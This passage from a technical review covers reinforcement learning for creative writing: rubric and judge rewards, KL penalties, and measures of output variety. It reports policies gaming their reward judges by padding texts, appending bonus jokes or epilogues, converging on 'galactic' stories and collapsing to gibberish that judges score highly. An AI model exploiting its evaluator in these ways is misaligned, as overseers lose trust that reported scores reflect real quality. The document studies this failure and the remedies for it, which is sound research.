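| Supervised, three-stage rubrics | 0.816 | 0.77 |
| Supervised and reinforcement learning, three-stage rubrics | 0.863 | 0.84 |

Reinforcement learning added 0.047 with either kind of rubric, about a quarter of the total gain of 0.182. Most of the rest came from supervised training with the better rubrics, but that part of the gain includes the benefit of having a rubric during the test, which the untrained model did not have.

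DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.796 on WritingBench without help and 0.864 when it revised its answers using rubrics from the small model that supplies them to Writer-R1. This required no training, and the higher score matches that of the fully trained 4-billion-parameter writer. For a developer who mainly wants better answers, writing a good rubric at the time of use may help more than using it as a training reward.

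Four experts also scored the texts. Their scores rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the 8-billion-parameter model, while LongWriter-Zero scored 0.684. The experts therefore also judged that the whole process improved the writing, though they used the same criteria as the automatic evaluators. They did not score the model before and after reinforcement learning, so the evidence for the 0.047 gain from that step comes only from the WritingBench scorer, the kind of model that had rewarded gibberish in the Writing-Zero project.

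Rubric rewards don't always improve creative writing. *RISE-RL* (2026) reports that ordinary training on rubric scores made Qwen3-4B's stories and other creative texts less coherent and worse in style.

### A trained reward model against a prompted judge

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, compared two sources of reward for writing Chinese greetings for festivals and other occasions, a much shorter form. One was a scalar reward model trained on 7,896 pairs. To label these pairs, one language-model agent listed a greeting's strengths, a second listed its weaknesses, a third reached a verdict, and a fourth reviewed it.

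The other was a prompted judge that answered only good or bad. A second model wrote bad greetings that were hard to recognise as bad, and the program revised the judge's instructions whenever the judge missed one or was wrong about a greeting with a known label.

Trained evaluators rated the greetings from 1 to 3 on five criteria. A greeting counted as excellent if its weighted average was at least 2. The weights are also fixed, and they allow the trade-off that RLMR is designed to prevent. A greeting with top marks for language and creativity passes with an average of 2.2, even if it gets the lowest mark for cultural appropriateness.

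| Policy (Qwen2.5-7B) | Excellent, common occasions | Excellent, ordinary occasions | Human creativity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.6% | 53.8% | 1.96 |
| Supervised | 90.0% | 86.2% | 2.37 |
| Supervised, then reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% | 2.42 |
| Supervised, then prompted judge | 93.0% | 90.2% | 2.35 |
| Prompted judge only | 95.0% | 92.4% | 2.65 |
| Reward model only | Did not converge | Did not converge | – |

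Wei and colleagues conclude that the prompted judge is superior, and the policy trained on it alone has the highest human score on all five criteria. But when both runs started from the supervised model, the one using the reward model produced a slightly larger share of excellent greetings. The judge's advantage in this experiment was that it worked without the supervised stage, which seems to have limited how creative the greetings could become. The paper reports only one attempt for each setting, so the reward model's failure could also be due to its particular scores or settings.

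The prompted judge was lenient, accepting 97.7% of the good greetings and about 27% of the bad ones on a separate test. That was apparently good enough for short texts, where a policy has little room for padding or commentary.

### How close the evaluators are to the training judges

The greetings study also used its two sources of reward as evaluators, which would usually be a reason to distrust the results, but the human ratings allow a check. For common occasions, the prompted judge rated 96.6% of the greetings from the policy trained with its rewards as excellent, and people rated 95.0% as excellent, so training had not opened much of a gap between the judge's ratings and people's.

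The other projects overlap in different ways.

| Project | Source of the training reward | Scorer of the main results | What people compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLMR | Reward model from Tencent; Qwen2.5-72B as verifier | Claude models | Full method against the writing score alone and the fixed average |
| RLCS | Judge trained on labels from screenwriters, Gemini and Claude | People | Full method against other judges and weights |
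| Writer-R1 | Qwen3-32B with a rubric | Fine-tuned Qwen model with criteria for each prompt | Finished model against the untrained one |
| Greetings | Reward model and prompted judge | The systems behind both rewards, and people | All the trained policies |

The training judge and main scorer are most alike in Writer-R1, where both are Qwen models that grade a text against criteria written for the prompt. A policy that learns to address such criteria one by one should score well with both, even if the text doesn't work as a whole.

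The best human evidence for the checkable part of the reward is RLMR's comparison with the policy trained on the writing score alone. However, only 51 of WriteEval's 890 prompts ask for fiction or stories. The others include contracts, business emails, project plans and poems. Checking requirements may matter less for fiction, because readers may forgive a good story for running 50 words over the limit, while a missed requirement can make a contract useless.

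## Long training runs on stories: over-optimisation and the KL penalty in practice

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested a story-writing policy at intervals during training and found that its stories got better and then worse while the training judge's score kept rising. Comparing only finished models would not have shown that the stories were better earlier in the run.

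They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a released model that was already post-trained, on LitBench's prompts, with LitBench's scalar reward model as the judge. Each of the 200 steps used 32 prompts and 16 drafts per prompt. The run used 6,400 prompts in total, about half a pass through the 12,414 available.

The outside measure was EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, a public benchmark. The policy writes 96 stories, and a language model, here GLM 5.2, marks each one on 22 criteria. The result is a score out of 100.

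| Training reward | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Reward model with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The first row shows ordinary over-optimisation, this time on fiction. On 971 prompts that the policy had not trained on, almost all of its final stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt was about. Counting a word doesn't require a judge, so this is firmer evidence of a problem than the four-point fall on the benchmark.

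Training also changed the reasoning that the model writes before each story, even though the reward model never received that reasoning as input. The share of reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the source of the prompts, rose from 1% at the start of training to 59% by the end. A draft's advantage applies to its reasoning as well as its story, so if thinking about the forum leads to stories that its readers would upvote, training reinforces both.

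### Penalties written during training

The second row of the table comes from a method called Dynalize, which keeps the reward model and subtracts points for bad habits as they appear. The reward for draft $y$ at training step $t$ is

$$R_t(y) = s(y) - \lambda\, n_t(y).$$

Here $s(y)$ is the reward model's score, and $n_t(y)$ is the number of habits from the current penalty list that appear in the draft. Baldo and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so a draft that scores 12 and shows three of the listed habits gets 10.5.

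Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent drafts, two from each of 16 prompts, along with their scores. It looks for flaws in the drafts that scored above their group's average, since training already discourages the rest. A flaw must appear in at least two groups, and a second check rejects any that repeats an existing penalty. At most one new penalty is added each time. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checks every new draft against the whole list, for about 100,000 checks over the run. A penalty is removed once none of the sampled drafts triggers it.

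The fiction run produced 15 different penalties. These are some of them:

| Added at step | Habit |
|---|---|
| 10 | Dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself |
| 25 | A story far longer than its idea can support |
| 40 | Stakes that grow to planetary or cosmic size |
| 50 | A sentimental epilogue after the story has ended |
| 95 | An opponent who gives in after one short speech |
| 135 | A twist in which the hero's guilty act turns out to have saved lives |
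| 175 | System logs or official documents in the middle of the story |

The description of the cosmic stakes mentions a sheep whose existence prevents the destruction of a continent.

Each penalty subtracts λ, or half a point, which under the Bradley–Terry model is the gap between two texts when 62% of readers prefer the higher-scoring one. This outweighs the gain from an epilogue that the reward model overrates by 0.3 points, but if the model overrates it by 0.8, the policy still gains 0.3 by writing one. Several of the penalties overlap despite the check for duplicates. A long story with a repetitive plot, a chain of revelations and an epilogue could trigger four and lose 2 points, so the method probably penalises length most heavily.

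The checking model is given one draft at a time, so it can't check whether too many stories are set in space. A penalty can only forbid a feature wherever it appears, even though the problem may be repetition. Baldo and colleagues make this point about a different task, where opening a reply with "Okay" is a problem only when most replies do it. This limit could do serious harm in fiction, because the penalty on documents would count against a story told partly through letters or an invoice, which may be the most inventive draft in its group.

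Even so, the results favour the penalty. The penalised run scored 60.5 at step 200, down from a peak of 62.1 but still above the other run's best checkpoint, so stopping that other run early would not have matched it. Yet the reward model scored the penalised policy's stories 1.26 points lower on average. If that gap held for each prompt, it would imply that readers choose the "galactic" stories 78% of the time.

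The benchmark scores also come from a language model, and here GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and marked the stories. Some of the gain may therefore come from training the policy to avoid whatever GLM 5.2 marks down. Baldo and colleagues checked for this in their other task, in which the policy replies to people in counselling. They had two other language models mark the same conversations, and those scores showed gains at least as large. They did not repeat the check on stories, and no human readers compared the two policies. The objection applies less to the decline in the first run, because GLM 5.2 had no part in that training.

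### Retraining the reward model on its known flaws

Developers who have a list of what the reward model overrates might prefer to fix the reward model. Baldo and colleagues tried this, but only in counselling. They added about 15,000 pairs to the roughly 30,000 examples the original reward model had learned from. Each pair contained two replies to the same message. The preferred reply already had a high score and triggered no penalty, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty.

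As in the first run, the policy trained on the new reward model improved and then got worse. It developed mostly different habits, which suggests that retraining fixed the flaws it targeted and the policy exploited others. The two reward models had nearly the same test accuracy, 78.5% and 78.6%, so test accuracy did not reveal either set of flaws.

A story judge might not behave the same way, since counselling replies are short and their reward model is private. But a policy can exaggerate many more features in a story than in a short reply, so there is little reason to expect a better result.

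### The funniest joke, according to GPT-4.1

A much smaller experiment shows the same drift in jokes, which readers can judge in a few seconds. *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT 4.1*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes training Qwen3-8B with GRPO to write jokes, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

The first reward was a rating from 1 to 5 for how funny a joke was, and Qwen kept repeating classic jokes. The experimenters then gave GPT-4.1 a longer rubric that also rewarded originality. The scores rose, but the jokes turned into strings of absurd events. Qwen also began adding "bonus jokes" at the end, which GPT-4.1 scored much higher than the experimenters thought they deserved.

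For the next attempt they asked GPT-4.1 to rate only humour, but to take originality into account. No joke scored more than 9 out of 10. One of the two top-scoring jokes was about a timeshare in hell, and the experimenters were worried by how highly GPT-4.1 rated jokes about people being scammed by the devil. They went back to an earlier checkpoint and trained again, but the new winner was also absurd. Going back to a checkpoint undoes what the policy has learned since then, but doesn't change which jokes the judge rates highly.

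Like the sentimental epilogues and the self-praise that policies in other projects appended to their texts, the bonus jokes come after the piece has properly ended. Such additions are an easy change for a policy to make because they leave the rest of the draft intact.

Comments below the post suggest that results depend heavily on the judge's instructions. One reader asked Claude 3.7 to rate one of the jokes, and it gave 6 out of 10 and a muddled explanation of why the joke was funny. When the reader added that some of the jokes would be bad and asked for complete honesty, the rating dropped to 3 and the criticism was accurate. Another reader reversed the reward and trained Qwen to write the least funny joke possible. Qwen wrote one about a dog who says "I'm not a dog person", which the reader found funnier than the jokes in the post.

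The post gives no training settings and no outside measure of quality, so it's an illustration rather than a test.

### How large a KL penalty would have to be

Baldo and colleagues trained the "galactic" policy with an update rule taken from the recipe for another model, Kimi K2.5. The rule includes a KL term, but the stories still converged on one theme. They don't give the term's weight or say which model it measures distance from, and they did no run without it.

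A rough calculation shows why this is unsurprising. Suppose 1% of the starting model's stories contain "galactic" and the word raises the reward model's score by one point. The odds of the word then start at 1 to 99, and the best policy for a given β multiplies them by $e^{1/\beta}$. To keep the word in fewer than half of the stories, β must satisfy

$$e^{1/\beta} < 99 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \beta > \frac{1}{\log 99} \approx 0.22.$$

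At β = 0.001, a common setting, the multiplier is $e^{1000}$. As with the hidden love letter, moving from 1% of stories to all of them adds only log 100, or about 4.6 nats, to the KL divergence.

### Comparing values of β on imitations of Mark Twain

Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, compared several values of β on stories. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write in the style of Mark Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens or Thomas Hardy, with a separate policy for each author.

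The reward is a weighted sum, with 60% for style, 30% for general quality as rated by a small language model, and 10% for writing roughly the right number of words and finishing with the line "THE END". The style score measures how closely a story resembles a passage from the author's own novel. The reward therefore uses human text, but the passage has a different plot and serves as a sample of style rather than a correct answer.

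Liu and colleagues trained the Twain policy with the KL coefficient β set to 0, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005. At 0.002 and above, the reward improved little and training often got worse partway through. The smaller values gave higher rewards and smoother curves, with 0.0005 slightly ahead of no penalty. They chose 0.0005 for all four authors and concluded that a weak constraint is enough.

That conclusion needs some care because they compared the values by training reward. A KL penalty is meant to give up some of that reward to protect against the judge's mistakes. Comparing reward alone measures the loss but not the protection, so it tends to favour a weak penalty.

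KL divergence grew rapidly with the larger values of β, although a stronger penalty should keep it smaller. The final optimum can't explain this. Rewards in this study lie between 0 and 1, and even at β = 0.005, a reward gap of 0.1 between two stories multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by $e^{20}$, or almost 500 million. All five values therefore allow the policy to concentrate eventually on a few high-scoring stories, so the differences between the runs must come from the path the policy took during training.

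One possible cause is the way GRPO normally estimates KL divergence. Suppose the starting model gives a word a probability of 10%, and the policy now gives it 0.1% but samples it anyway. The ratio $q$ is 100, and the estimate for this word is $q - 1 - \log q$, or about 94. When the estimate is part of the loss, it pushes the word's probability back up with a strength of $\beta(q-1)$, which is about 0.5 at β = 0.005. Liu and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in their runs were always below 1 and probably well below 0.5. The penalty on a single surprising word could then outweigh the judge's score for the story. Nobody has tested this explanation on their runs, but it is consistent with training becoming less stable as the penalty gets stronger.

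The finished Twain policy scored 0.96 out of 1 for style, compared with 0.66 for the much larger gpt-oss-120b. The style judge that gave these scores also supplied the training reward. All training used the same 50 plots, which Liu and colleagues warn can encourage repeated structures, such as similar openings.

### Comparing values of β on cartoon captions

Lange's (2026) master's thesis, *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, tested β with a reward that used no reference answers. Lange trained Qwen3-4B to write captions for *New Yorker* cartoons from descriptions of the pictures. One part of the reward came from a reward model trained on people's ratings of captions, and another measured how surprising and relevant a caption was.

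With β at 0.04, the policy hardly changed, and Lange suspected that the penalty was the cause. The next runs used β at 0, 0.005 and 0.01 with three versions of the reward, for 1,500 steps each. The policy still hardly changed. In every run, even with no penalty, the weights moved by less than 0.2% from the fine-tuned starting model.

The training program itself worked. When Lange replaced the reward with a simple one for captions above a minimum length, the new reward rose by 26% in 500 steps. Drafting captions in larger groups of 8, 16 or 32 per cartoon didn't help either.

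Raising the learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the weights, did change the policy. Lange raised it in steps from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $5 \times 10^{-4}$. With the humour judge alone, a rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ lifted the average score from 0.85 to 1.09, but the policy now gave the same useless answer to all 44 cartoons in the validation set. Collapsed policies in these runs produced strings such as "sorry", "myth myth myth" or only spaces, which the humour judge scored above the starting model's 44 different captions. Lange had hoped that adding the reward for surprise and relevance would protect against this, but it made the policy collapse at a lower learning rate.

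People also ranked captions from the more cautious training, in 920 judgements. They rated these captions no higher than the fine-tuned model's, and strongly preferred captions written by humans. The humour judge had ranked the trained policies' captions above the human ones about 60% of the time.

Lange's experiment varies only β, but it uses a learning rate at which the policy barely moves, so the penalty had almost no divergence to restrain. Comparing several values of β at the higher learning rates would have been far more informative.

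### What the published runs report

Few writing projects publish enough detail to tell what kept their training stable. The table covers runs with some published information on settings or collapse. A dash means that the main text of the paper or post doesn't give the setting.

| Run | β | Clipping | Learning rate | Length of run | What happened to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldo and colleagues, reward model alone | KL term of unstated weight | Used, limits not stated | $10^{-6}$ | 200 steps | Nearly every story "galactic" |
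| Liu and colleagues, author's style | 0.0005, after trying 0 to 0.005 | Gradient size capped at 0.35 | $1$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | One pass in early tests | Reward stalled or fell at 0.002 and above |
| Lange, captions | 0 to 0.04 | Never took effect in the basic run | $5 \times 10^{-7}$, then up to $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1,500 steps for the β comparison | Hardly moved, then collapsed at higher rates |
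| Jia and colleagues, scalar judge | – | – | $10^{-6}$ | – | Unreadable text |
| Jia and colleagues, pairwise judge | – | – | $10^{-6}$ | – | No collapse reported |
| Liao and colleagues, writing score alone | – | – | – | – | Long answers that ignored instructions |
| *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT 4.1* | – | – | – | – | Absurd jokes with extras |

Liu and colleagues capped the gradient size, which scales down any update whose overall size is too large, whichever tokens caused it. This cap is separate from GRPO's clipping of token probabilities.

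Jia and colleagues print one training objective with a KL term and one without, and don't say which their algorithm follows. They add that they lacked the computing resources to study the effect of their various settings. If the stable run and the run that turned to gibberish had different KL settings, pairwise judging may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Why some recipes leave the penalty out

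DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, has no KL term in its objective. According to Jia and colleagues, it also sets separate upper and lower limits for clipping, skips prompts on which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, gives each token equal weight in the update, and adjusts the reward for overlong answers.

Ou and colleagues argue for dropping the KL penalty because long reasoning runs take a model far from its starting point anyway, so a penalty that pulls it back works against what it has learned. Dropping the penalty also saves memory, because the program no longer has to load a frozen copy of the model. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025), which trains a model to plan the next chapter of a book, keeps the penalty but uses the frozen copy for two purposes: to calculate the KL term and to serve as the story generator on which the reward depends.

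The argument for dropping the KL penalty comes from long reasoning runs, and it depends on the kind of judge. A program that compares a final number with the correct one stays just as reliable when the policy has moved far from its starting point, so distance alone does no harm. DAPO was built for this setting, and its rule for skipping prompts requires a correct answer to check against. A learned judge of stories becomes less reliable as the drafts grow less like those it was trained on. Developers who copy the objective from mathematics into a writing run therefore remove a safeguard that matters more for writing.

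In the earlier experiments on general instructions, raising β from 0.001 to 0.1 did not stop a policy from exploiting a judge that gave only scores. This suggests that the KL penalty is a weak safeguard and that the policy may need some other restraint.

Nearly every recipe includes clipping, but it doesn't limit how much the policy changes in total over many batches. It may also have no effect, as in Lange's basic run, where no token reached the limit. Clipping matters more when drafts come from an older version of the policy, because the current probabilities have had time to change. Baldo and colleagues generate drafts while updating the policy, and discard any draft that is more than eight steps behind.

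A small learning rate delays a bad policy but does not stop training from heading towards one. Lange agrees, concluding that the captions stayed sensible at the lowest rate only because the policy changed too slowly to reach the judge's errors. A rate of $10^{-6}$ was not low enough to prevent over-optimisation in either the "galactic" run or the scalar-judge run of Jia and colleagues.

Early stopping works if the developer can tell when to stop. Keeping the best checkpoint of the "galactic" run instead of the last one would have saved 4.1 points. That figure slightly overstates the benefit, because the same benchmark was used both to pick the best checkpoint and to score it. Finding that checkpoint also required repeated testing with a large language model.

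Some warning signs take much less work to check. A developer can track the average length of the drafts and check whether unusual words are appearing in more and more of them. They can also run a test that doesn't involve the judge, such as the instruction-following test that revealed the flaws in the policy Liao and colleagues trained on the writing score alone. Any of these checks would have revealed the problem without anyone having to rate a story.

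Other restraints act on the reward. Penalties such as those in Dynalize discourage particular features, whereas a KL penalty discourages change in general. Targeting particular features is an advantage for fiction, because a good writing policy may need to move far from the starting model's habits. But a person or model has to identify a bad habit before training can discourage it.

### The missing experiment

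No published comparison among these runs shows whether a KL penalty protects the quality of stories. Liu and colleagues varied β on stories but measured only the reward, and Lange varied it in a setting where the policy hardly changed. The most useful next step would be to repeat the "galactic" run with several values of β, including zero and at least one as large as 0.2, and have people read stories from each stage of training.

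The stories would have to come from checkpoints at the same KL divergence rather than the same step. A run with a penalty changes the policy more slowly, so at step 200 it may look better only because the policy has changed less. Gao and colleagues found this with their stand-in for true quality, where the penalty acted much like stopping early. If readers still preferred the stories from the penalised run, the penalty would have produced a better policy, and if they didn't, a developer could stop sooner and save the memory the penalty requires.

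## Measurements of variety in trained models' writing

A judge that scores one story at a time can't detect that a policy keeps writing the same story. If a policy writes a thousand stories about a piano tuner who finds a hidden letter, and each deserves an 8, the judge gives the same scores it would give a thousand different stories of equal quality. Moving probability between texts with equal scores doesn't change the expected reward, so the reward model's scores could keep rising in the "galactic" run while nearly every story turned to one theme.

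A pairwise judge picks the better of two drafts without measuring how similar they are, and a user who asks for a single story can't tell whether the model's other stories are much the same. Researchers therefore sample many texts from a model and measure variety across the whole collection.

### Measures of sameness

The most direct measure of variety is the number of distinct outputs per prompt. NoveltyBench has 100 open-ended prompts and uses a classifier to group equivalent answers, then counts the groups. If a model writes ten stories about a piano, seven involving a letter and three involving mice, the count might be only two.

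Embedding distance measures how much texts differ, rather than requiring a yes-or-no decision. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine distance between two lists is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are unrelated. The average distance over all pairs gives a single score for the collection. The Vendi score uses the same information to calculate an effective number of different texts, so 16 copies of one story score 1 and 16 unrelated stories score 16.

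Repeated names are easier to check, because anyone can count them. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, calculate the probability that two characters picked at random from a collection share a name. If name $i$ occurs $c_i$ times among $N$ characters, this probability is

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i - 1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

With ten characters, of whom four are called Elias, two Mara and the rest something unique, it is (12 + 2)/90, or about 16%.

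These measures can move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) sampled 16 stories per prompt from versions of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Between the base model and the finished reasoning model, a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model wrote similar stories in varied wording. Some of the rise in wording variety may be an artefact, because the researchers sampled the base model with less randomness than its developers recommend, which can make a base model repeat itself.

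### The stages at which variety falls

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared four checkpoints of OLMo 32B: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO on preference pairs, and after the final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They cut 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker* at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, and had each checkpoint write five continuations from each point. They did the same with 330 stories from writing workshops and a public website.

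The table gives the *New Yorker* results. Style variance is computed from embeddings that capture style and not content. The last column shows how unevenly a story moves between topics, with higher values for stories that dwell on some topics and jump to others.

| Text | Style variance across stories (human = 1) | Style variance among continuations of one opening (base = 1) | Unevenness of topic jumps |
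|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.00 | – | 0.105 |
| Base model | 6.03 | 1.00 | 0.096 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.089 |
| After DPO | 0.49 | 0.37–0.43 | 0.081 |
| After verifiable rewards | 0.52 | 0.37–0.43 | 0.081 |

Variety across stories falls most during supervised fine-tuning, while variety among repeated attempts at the same story falls most during DPO. Part of the fall during supervised fine-tuning may come from a change in the prompt, because the base model received only the opening of the story, while the later checkpoints also received an instruction to continue it. The base model's variance is also six times the human level, so it isn't a standard to aim for.

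Training with verifiable rewards changed little, which is unsurprising because those rewards didn't score stories. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test reinforcement learning against a writing judge, and DPO is the nearest stage to it.

The stories' emotional content suggests that training does more than trim the base model's excesses. Conflict appeared in about 47% of the base model's sentences, 20% of the human ones and 7.5% of the final model's, so training reduced it to well below the human level. The final model's continuations also had almost the same style whichever source the opening came from, although the *New Yorker* stories differ sharply from the others. The researchers didn't ask readers whether the continuations felt flatter.

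The data and the training method change together in a single series of checkpoints, so Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 that went through the same kinds of training on different data. The "Think" version was trained to imitate reasoning by two other models, while the "Instruct" version was trained on a broader mix of data. A third group, "RL-Zero", was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The figures below are changes in embedding distance as a share of the base model's distance, averaged over 15 tasks, one of which is story writing.

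| Version | Supervised stage | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Instruct's supervised training began from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its variety, so the same method reduced variety with one dataset and restored some of it with the next. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also reports that supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data.

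On the story prompts, the number of effectively different stories in 16 fell from about 6.9 to about 2.6 for both Think and Instruct. A language-model judge still preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety on stories, but the judge preferred its stories in only about half of the comparisons, so its training seems to have barely changed its story writing. This result shows that reinforcement learning on other tasks doesn't have to reduce variety in fiction, but it doesn't show what happens when the reward is for fiction.

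### Elias, the lighthouse and the word "light"

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, using five prompts such as "Write a story." At least one word from a set of just 11 appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" is in 51.2% of them, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. "Elias" appears about 900 times as often as in contemporary English novels.

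Prompts this short leave every choice to the model, which makes repetition easy to find, though Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts. The count also doesn't measure whether a lighthouse story is dull or original, and two stories with the same setting may have quite different plots.

In poetry, models repeat vocabulary. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated about 1.13 million poems with 16 open models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 topics. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other habits are specific to one model family. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

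The overlap between two whole poems is the number of content words they share divided by the number found in either. Haiku on the same topic overlapped most, at 0.159, and couplets least, at 0.082.

The models can produce far more words than they habitually use. Each produced about 9,800 to 20,100 distinct pairs of rhyming words, counting only rhymes within two lines of each other. But the most common 1% of pairs made up 31% to 50% of all rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 published poems. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the top 1% usually makes up a larger share of a larger collection. Still, the pattern fits the theory that training rarely removes an option and mostly makes it improbable.

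Forbidding a model's favourite words leads it to favour others. Mozo Quesada and colleagues generated 44,782 stories in four languages with 20 models. When they told each model not to use its 20 most common names, those names nearly vanished, but new ones took their place. Gemma, for example, produced 44 characters called Hemlock. The share of characters with a real first name fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to avoid overused phrases also developed a new favourite name, Fitzwilliam. A training reward that penalises particular habits could easily have the same effect.

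A method that keeps track of names used in earlier stories worked better. The model writes the story with placeholders and proposes five sets of names, and a program then rejects any set containing a name that has become too common. The chance that two characters share a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%, but the method used 3.3 times as many tokens. Three readers compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them, and showed no significant preference between these stories and the ordinary ones. However, nothing in the results suggests that the plots became more varied.

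### Data, taste or optimisation

One explanation for the sameness is the post-training data. Hamilton and Mimno searched the stories in OLMo 3's post-training data and found one of the 11 words in 3.0% of the supervised fine-tuning stories, 8.0% of the DPO stories and 10.9% of the reinforcement learning stories. All three shares are far below 88%, so the model didn't simply copy the frequencies in this data. "Elias" occurs about 53 times per million words in the post-training stories, compared with 3 in contemporary novels and 2,400 in the generated stories. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each preference pair, so they can't say whether lighthouse stories were preferred over the alternatives. They speculate that training steers models away from the adult content and copyrighted characters common in the other stories, but leave testing this to later research.

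Another explanation is that people prefer conventional writing. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that annotators tend to prefer answers to which a base model gives a higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would therefore still favour conventional writing. Language-model judges seem to share this preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that they favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. Its own experiments indicate that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable text as a judge, so using a judge from an earlier stage of training probably wouldn't help much.

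Optimisation can turn a slight taste into an overwhelming one. Suppose a text's score is its quality $q(y)$ plus a small bonus for familiarity, $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Putting this into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model writes about the hidden letter four times as often as about mice, and the two stories are equally good. With α = 0.1, readers prefer the letter only 53% of the time. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 2, and the odds of the letter rise from 4:1 to 16:1. At β = 0.01 the exponent is 11, and the odds are about four million to one. Without the familiarity bonus, the odds would stay at 4:1 for any β.

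Different experiments can test different parts of this.

| Design | What it can test |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one model, as in *Narrative Flattening* | When variety falls, but not why |
| Same kinds of training on different data, by Karouzos and colleagues | The data |
| Annotators choosing between equally correct answers | Taste |
| Equal rewards for two answers, by GX-Chen and colleagues | Optimisation without any taste |
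| One model before and after GRPO with a reward model | Taste and optimisation together |

The equal-reward test ended with a single answer in nearly every run, so optimisation alone can cause collapse, at least in a toy problem. The last design is closest to training a model to write. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 10,000 chat prompts, and the number of distinct answers per NoveltyBench prompt fell from 5.28 to 2.08. The starting model had already been through post-training, so this loss was in addition to any that post-training had caused.

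Separating the effect of the reward model's preferences from that of optimisation would require repeating that run with a reward model trained on pairs in which the preferred text is no more familiar than the rejected one. None of these studies did this. On present evidence, the data seem to play a large part in determining which story a model converges on, while the reward model's preferences and optimisation strengthen the tendency towards that story.

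### Rewards that pay for variety

If the reward ignores variety, the obvious remedy is to add it. Diversified GRPO, which Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, adapted from an earlier form of DPO, multiplies a draft's quality by its average embedding distance from the rest of its group:

$$r_i = Q_i \cdot \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} d(y_i, y_j).$$

In an example with four drafts for the piano prompt, three are nearly identical letter stories with a quality of 0.9, and the fourth is a clumsier story about mice with a quality of 0.5. The letter stories are at distance 0 from one another and 0.6 from the mice story, so each has a mean distance of 0.2 from the other three drafts, while the mice story has a mean distance of 0.6.

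| Reward | Each letter story | Mouse story |
|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Quality × mean distance | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Quality × share of other drafts that are distinct (DARLING) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Quality, plus distance if quality is at least 2/3 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

With quality alone as the reward, GRPO gives each letter story an advantage of 0.58 and the mouse story −1.73. Multiplying quality by distance exactly reverses the signs, so training now makes the rare idea more likely, and the policy may later learn to write it well. The risk is that training can also favor much weaker writing, since the mouse story would still have received a higher reward than the others with any quality above 0.3, a third of theirs.

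How a developer scales the quality term also matters. Albalak and colleagues pass the reward model's score through a logistic curve centred on −5, so a score of 0 gives a quality of 0.993 and a score of 5 gives 0.99995. Differences in reward among reasonable drafts then come almost entirely from distance. In their tests on Qwen3-8B, diversified GRPO raised the number of distinct answers out of 64 from 18.1 to 37.1 and lowered quality from 90.5 to 87.5 out of 100.

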